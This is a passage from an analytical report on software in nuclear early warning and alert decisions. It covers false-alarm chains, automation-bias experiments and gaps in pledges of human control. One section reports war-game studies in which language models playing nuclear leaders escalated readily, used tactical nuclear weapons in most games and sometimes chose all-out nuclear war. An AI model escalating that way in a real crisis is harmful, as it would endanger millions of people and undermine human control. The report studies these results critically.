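2. A recalls bomber crews from leave as a cheap precaution.
3. B's system detects the returning crews within hours, and B moves some missile launchers out of their garages.
4. A's system detects the launchers and counts them as a second sign of attack.
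5. A starts loading its bombers, and B's system detects that too.

The mistake at step 4 does the most harm. If A's software treats the launcher movement as an independent alarm, its estimate jumps from 4.5 percent to about 69 percent. But B moved the launchers because of A's recall. Suppose B would respond to such a recall by moving launchers 95 percent of the time if it were planning an attack and 80 percent of the time if it weren't. The movement is then very weak evidence and should raise the estimate only to about 5 percent.

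To avoid this mistake, the software needs a record of what its own side has done and when the adversary could have noticed. Secret alerts make this record hard to keep, because officials as secretive as those who ran Nixon's 1969 test might not enter them in a warning database.

Slow intelligence has sometimes slowed the response to an adversary's moves, as in 1983, when American analysts took about a week to notice the halt in Soviet flights. Governments could deliberately restore some of that delay by requiring a review before any step the other side can see. They could also keep each response smaller than the move that prompted it, as Soviet leaders generally did. Both choices would leave a government less prepared if the attack were real, but a review of a few hours would make little difference to a force that needs a day to get ready.

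The same kind of chain could run much faster in computer networks. BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* describes a scenario from a dialogue between American and Chinese experts. A defensive AI system responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for a deliberate attack and retaliates before officials can find out what happened. Nuclear alerts leave more chances to stop, because people have to load the bombers and drive the launchers.

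### Do people trust the machine too much?

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgment, would make a wrong score more dangerous. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin tested for it in 236 cadets at West Point, the American army academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public who had attended university and were no older than 25. The public sample came from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, reported in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

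Each person had seven or ten seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to an adversary. The experimenters then showed them a suggestion, attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and let them change their answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of trials and the public did so in 9.0 percent. The totals behind those percentages appear to include trials in which the AI was right. For only the trials with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues used a model to estimate rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

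Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. This figure probably exaggerates people's distrust. The cadets had 516 trials, and the AI should have been right in about half of them, so their 229 rejections would mean they refused nearly nine in ten correct suggestions. Many of the cadets had probably identified the aircraft correctly the first time and had no reason to switch.

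People sometimes reject a machine's correct output, though. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's computer had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, decided it was not.

The cadets paid more attention to how thoroughly an adviser had been tested than to whether it was a machine. They changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6 percent when they described it as still being tested. The public responded almost the same way to both descriptions. Relying on testing makes sense for recognizing aircraft, but it could mislead the cadets about nuclear warning, where "extensively tested" could only mean tested on exercises, conventional wars or simulations.

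The study gives some reason to think that well-prepared officers will not simply follow a system's advice, although it cannot show that their training is the reason. It measured only whether people followed bad advice, not whether they failed to act when a system gave no warning, which is how a government might miss a real mobilization. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. People might therefore be least likely to doubt a warning system that had correctly reported no attack for twenty years. Judging an aircraft in ten seconds is also very different from deciding over several hours whether to arm bombers.

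### Language models in simulated crises

A government might also ask a language model whether to raise the alert level. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarizes discouraging results from the first experiments with models in military crises. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US-China crisis scenario. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the scenario was framed.

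Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, ran a longer simulation in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. They played 21 games, totalling 329 turns. On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action. The action did not have to match the intention. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Random accidents sometimes turned a nuclear move into a more extreme one, and the opponent could not tell that the change was accidental.

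At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear moves. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline but won 75 percent of the games with one, because it escalated much more readily under a deadline.

The models also made different errors about their opponents' aggression, which GPT-5.2 underestimated on average and Gemini overestimated. Two agencies could therefore give the same evidence to different models and receive warnings that erred in opposite directions.

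In the most relevant scenario, players were told that failing to act first meant certain destruction and that their intelligence agencies had "high confidence" that the opponent was in the final stages of preparing a nuclear strike. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn. In another game of the same scenario, Claude de-escalated and suggested that both sides might be misreading defensive preparations, the possibility a warning analyst would most need to consider.

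This scenario leaves out the hardest part of an alert decision, which is working out whether the other side is preparing to attack. Leaders in 1973 and 1983 had to do this, but Payne's players received the answer in their instructions. Their list of moves also had no separate option to raise readiness. The closest choices were announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration and deploying tactical weapons forward. Players could not load only some of their bombers while requesting another satellite photograph.

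The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game, so a model that escalated may have been playing to win. The results are therefore better evidence of how models respond to goals and deadlines than of what they would advise a president to do. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions, and newer models have since replaced all three that played, as he expected.

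*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to proliferation and arms control. A useful test for alerts would give models disguised evidence from cases such as 1969 and 1983, mixed with invented cases in which an attack followed. It would let them wait, request information or recommend individual measures, and it would count both false alarms and missed attacks.

### Do promises of human control cover alerts?

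People still order nuclear alerts, and no government has publicly proposed handing that decision to software. But most promises about human control cover only the use of nuclear weapons, so they would not prevent a government from doing so. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to BusinessLive's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). Software could recall bomber crews or even raise an alert level without contradicting that statement.

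American law has a similar gap. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 set a policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, but it does not mention alert levels.

India took the same position at the United Nations in October 2026, saying that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) notes that India also backs measures to take weapons off alert, but through a separate resolution dating from 1998. Even India, which has raised both AI and readiness, therefore treats them as separate subjects.

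An older promise comes closer to covering warning software. In a working paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, cited by Chernavskikh and Palayer, France, Britain and the United States promised human control over actions critical to informing decisions on nuclear use and to carrying them out. Strategic warning can inform such a decision. But a government could argue that raising an alert is separate from deciding on nuclear use, or that it has kept its promise as long as an analyst looks at the software's output. The 2026 review conference ended in May without a consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), so it produced no clearer commitment.

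In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a broader resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) quotes its demand for human control and oversight over the "command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons". The resolution probably covers alert orders, which pass through those systems, but it may not cover intelligence software that only advises analysts. It is not legally binding, and six of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States and Russia, voted against it.

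Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the broadest and vaguest promise after President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* quotes him as saying they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions". Taken literally, that includes every decision to alert. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). Neither government has explained how it would work.

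Even a binding promise that explicitly covered alerts would solve only part of the problem, because a person could give every order and still do whatever the software recommended. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* warns that automation bias can turn the final decision-maker into a mere observer of the machine's decisions. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants Washington and Beijing to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. For alerts, a useful definition would require that officials see the underlying evidence and have time to question it.

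### Reducing the risk

The simplest remedy is to express the uncertainty in each alarm as a range of probabilities, such as 0.5 to 32 percent, and to state the base-rate assumption that produces it. The alarm should also show which signs share a source or cause, so that officials do not count one exercise as three separate warnings. The West Point results modestly support this approach, since the cadets adjusted their behavior when they learned how well tested an adviser was. But a leader under pressure may still remember only the highest number, and more detail will not help if nobody has time to read it.

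Agencies could also assign analysts to argue for the innocent explanation. This would have helped Soviet analysts in October 1969 but done harm in early October 1973, when American analysts already believed that the Egyptian and Syrian preparations were innocent. The exercise works better if both sides must make predictions. If trucks have arrived for an inspection, for example, they should leave within two days and no warheads should move. A language model could draft both explanations quickly, but people would need to check that the drafts did not repeat the assumptions behind the original alarm.

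Another remedy is to start with small steps that are easy to reverse. In the earlier example, a full alert was worth ordering only when the chance of an attack exceeded 4.8 percent. A first step with a tenth of the benefit and a hundredth of the downside would be worth taking at about 0.5 percent. Leaders warned of a 4.5 percent chance of attack could then add staff to command posts and cancel leave without loading any bombers.

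With low thresholds, however, commanders would take such steps often, and the other side's software might detect them each time. The best first steps are therefore those that an adversary cannot easily see or that do nothing to prepare an attack, such as requesting more satellite images or testing communications. Orders could also expire after two days unless a senior official renewed them. Standing down would then be less embarrassing, because it would no longer require a separate decision.

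If governments notified each other of exercises in advance, warning systems could prevent many false alarms by comparing what they detected with what the other side had announced. But they should not simply ignore announced exercises. Suppose exercises caused all the false alarms in the earlier example and the adversary announced nine out of ten. Ignoring the announced ones would cut the false-alarm rate from 2 percent of weeks to 0.2 percent. But if an attacker would disguise its preparations as an announced exercise half the time, the system would detect fewer than half of real preparations instead of 95 percent. It would be safer to monitor announced exercises for departures from the announcement, such as warheads leaving a depot that was not supposed to take part.

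Governments could notify each other of real alerts too, as Washington did when it told Moscow about the alert of 11 September 2001. A government can use the call to explain the cause before the other side's analysts have to guess, though it cannot prove that the alert is defensive.

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, but it does not yet seem designed for this purpose. The experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly discussed accidental cyberattacks and AI agents breaking into computer networks. One of them, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, said news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the arrangement has no means of enforcement or verification.

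The two governments could extend the channel to cover false alarms that had already led to visible military measures. A government might not want to admit that its warning software had failed, since this could show an adversary how to deceive it. But it could say, without explaining the fault, that it had recalled its crews because of an alarm it now believed was false, and that it was sending them home.
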